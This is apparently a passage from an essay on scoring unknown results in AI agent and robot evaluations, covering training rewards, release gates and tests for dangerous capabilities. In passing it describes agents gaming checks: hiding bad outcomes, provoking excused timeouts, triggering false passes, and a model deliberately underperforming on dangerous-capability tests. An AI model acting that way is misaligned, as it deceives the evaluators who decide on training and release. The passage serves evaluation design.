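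Being able to stay silent about a result can also affect how the agent does the work. In *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018), an agent chooses a project and may later be able to show how it turned out. Under Dye's assumption, the agent favours riskier projects, even ones with lower expected returns, because it can show a good outcome and let a bad one pass for missing evidence. The paper also considers a challenger who wants the observer to think less of the project and may also have evidence. The agent then takes too much risk if it has better access to the evidence than the challenger, and too little if it has worse access. If their access is equal, the agent chooses efficiently. This is an argument for checking robots' work with cameras that the evaluator controls.

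Evaluators can also restore some of the conditions for unravelling. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes a hedge fund that traded privately before it opened to investors. The investors don't know when trading began, so the fund can leave out its early losses. A robot laboratory can prevent similar omissions by starting every recording itself and numbering the sensor readings. If the sensor also logs its own faults, the log proves that a real dropout left no readings to disclose.

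### Are false passes worse?

The third premise is weaker for training than it looks. One percentage point of random false passes reduces the training signal, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, by the same amount as one point of random false fails. A strict default still protects against false passes that the agent can cause, such as those for answers containing the word "python".

False fails can also do serious damage. *AgentCPM-Explore* (AgentCPM Team, 2026) describes training a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, to search the web. The team argues that such a model is especially sensitive to wrong rewards, and that frequently punishing correct reasoning can make training collapse. The team filters out doubtful runs rather than trying to determine what caused the failure. If a failed run coincides with a server error or a tool timeout, the software drops the run or gives it a neutral reward.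 It also discards extremely long failed runs, because the mistake could be anywhere in them.

This default is the opposite of SmartSnap's, and it depends on evidence about the cause. A server's error code is fairly trustworthy evidence that the agent wasn't at fault, because it comes from outside the agent. A slow response is weaker evidence, because the agent may have made an unreasonable request. A trainer who excuses every timeout gives the agent an incentive to cause timeouts when it is doing badly.

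### Blaming the agent for the camera

Opponents of the strict default first object that it adds noise. If a badly placed camera hides a fifth of all runs at random, scoring those runs 0 wrongly fails a fifth of the successes. An otherwise perfect checker then has J = 0.8 instead of 1. The damage is greater if the best way to grasp a mug blocks the camera, as in the last row of the table of approaches, because training then pushes the robot towards a worse grasp.

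Counting unknowns as failures can also distort what developers work on. A robot that puts mugs in drawers will have many more unknowns than one that puts them on an open shelf. The rule therefore exaggerates the difficulty of drawer tasks relative to shelf tasks, which gives a developer who wants a good score a reason to prefer shelf tasks.

Counting an unknown result against the agent may also be unfair, or at least obscure what went wrong. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends assessing an outcome separately from explaining a failure, and notes that physical evidence may be partial or delayed. Rosset and colleagues make a similar separation for web agents by scoring process and outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall gets full credit for process, although the outcome is a failure because the user has nothing. Sold-out products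 and tests meant to keep out bots are also beyond the agent's control. The agent does lose process points for claiming success without evidence, which it could have avoided. Under this scheme, a robot would lose no process points for a broken force sensor but might lose some for reporting that its grip had been gentle.

Other designs put more of the burden on the checker. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) requires conclusive evidence to find that the agent broke a requirement, but accepts weaker evidence that it met one. A crash or timeout gives the result "failed", which here means that the check itself failed. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checkers for agent tasks, tells the model to skip any requirement that can't be checked with the available kinds of evidence. That avoids blaming the agent for missing equipment, but in a laboratory without a force sensor it would remove the grip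 criterion, and a robot that squeezed far too hard could pass.

An evaluator who wants the work to be visible could add a requirement to the robot's instructions, such as "keep the inside of the drawer in view until the mug is at rest". If the robot then blocks the camera, there is clear evidence that it failed that criterion, while the mug's location remains unknown. The requirement may still slow the robot or force a clumsier grasp, but the evaluator has chosen that tradeoff openly, and the robot's developers know about it beforehand.

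### When failure is the reassuring answer

In the cases discussed so far, success is the good outcome, so treating an unknown as a failure is cautious. It isn't cautious in tests for dangerous capabilities, where failure is the reassuring result. These tests measure whether a model *could* do something harmful, such as help with a serious cyberattack.

Suppose a model attempts such a task 20 times. It fails 16 times, and the evaluators lose the final state of the other 4 runs when the logging system crashes. The test shows only that the model succeeded in between 0 and 4 of the runs. If software records the 4 unknown results as failures, the score is 0 out of 20, and a reader will conclude that the model couldn't do the task. But a single success among those 4 would have shown that it could, and someone who misuses a model can try more than 20 times.

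The rule "if unknown, return 0" is therefore cautious when testing whether a household robot grips gently, but reckless when testing whether a model has a dangerous ability. In both tests, whoever wants to release the system has the burden of proof. The robot's developer has to show that the robot grips gently, and the model's developer has to show that the model lacks the ability, but an unknown result supports neither claim.

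The disclosure argument also reverses in a test for a dangerous capability. Grossman and Milgrom's buyers assume the worst because the seller wants to look good, but here a developer who hopes to release the model benefits if it looks weak, and so might a model that had learned to do badly on such tests. If either could have influenced which evidence survived, a sceptical evaluator would assume that the model succeeded in any run with a missing result. That assumption is too harsh if the logging system crashed for unrelated reasons, as it is with an accidental occlusion. If every lost run counted as a success, a laboratory's models would look more dangerous simply because its equipment was worse. The evaluators should repeat the 4 runs, and until then report that they have not ruled out the capability.

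### Four uses of the same verdict

The default should therefore depend on what the verdict is for:

| Use | Question | Default for an unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Has the developer shown that the system is safe enough? | Don't approve the release yet. |
| Training reward | Which behaviour should become more frequent? | Leave the run out if independent evidence shows a cause outside the agent's control. Otherwise give no reward for success. |
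| Capability score | What can the system do? | Report a range. If the capability is dangerous, base precautions on the upper end. |
| Retry trigger | Should the agent act again? | Look before acting. |

A release gate can withhold approval over an unknown result without recording it as a failure. Engineers need the two kept separate because they have to fix the gripper if the robot squeezed too hard, but fix the sensor and repeat the run if the force record has a gap.

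The rule for training is the hardest to apply, because the trainer often can't tell what caused an unknown result. A trainer can start by giving no reward for unexplained cases, check a random sample of them by hand, and relax the rule if the agent succeeded in them about as often as in the rest. SmartSnap's small reward for relevant evidence could also help if the agent is able to produce such evidence.

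Deciding whether to retry differs from other uses of an unknown result because the agent can still change the outcome. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that an agent using software tools should continue if it can't yet prove that it has finished. Missing proof doesn't show that the agent is stuck, so giving up requires a separate decision. But continuing doesn't have to mean repeating the last action. If an agent has sent a payment and the confirmation page fails to load, it should check the account first, because treating the unknown as a failure could mean paying twice.

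The earlier result should stay on record whatever the agent finds. In *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a successful retry adds a new record and leaves the failed attempt in the history. Keeping an "unknown" in the same way would let an evaluator count how often the robot had to open the drawer to check what it had done.
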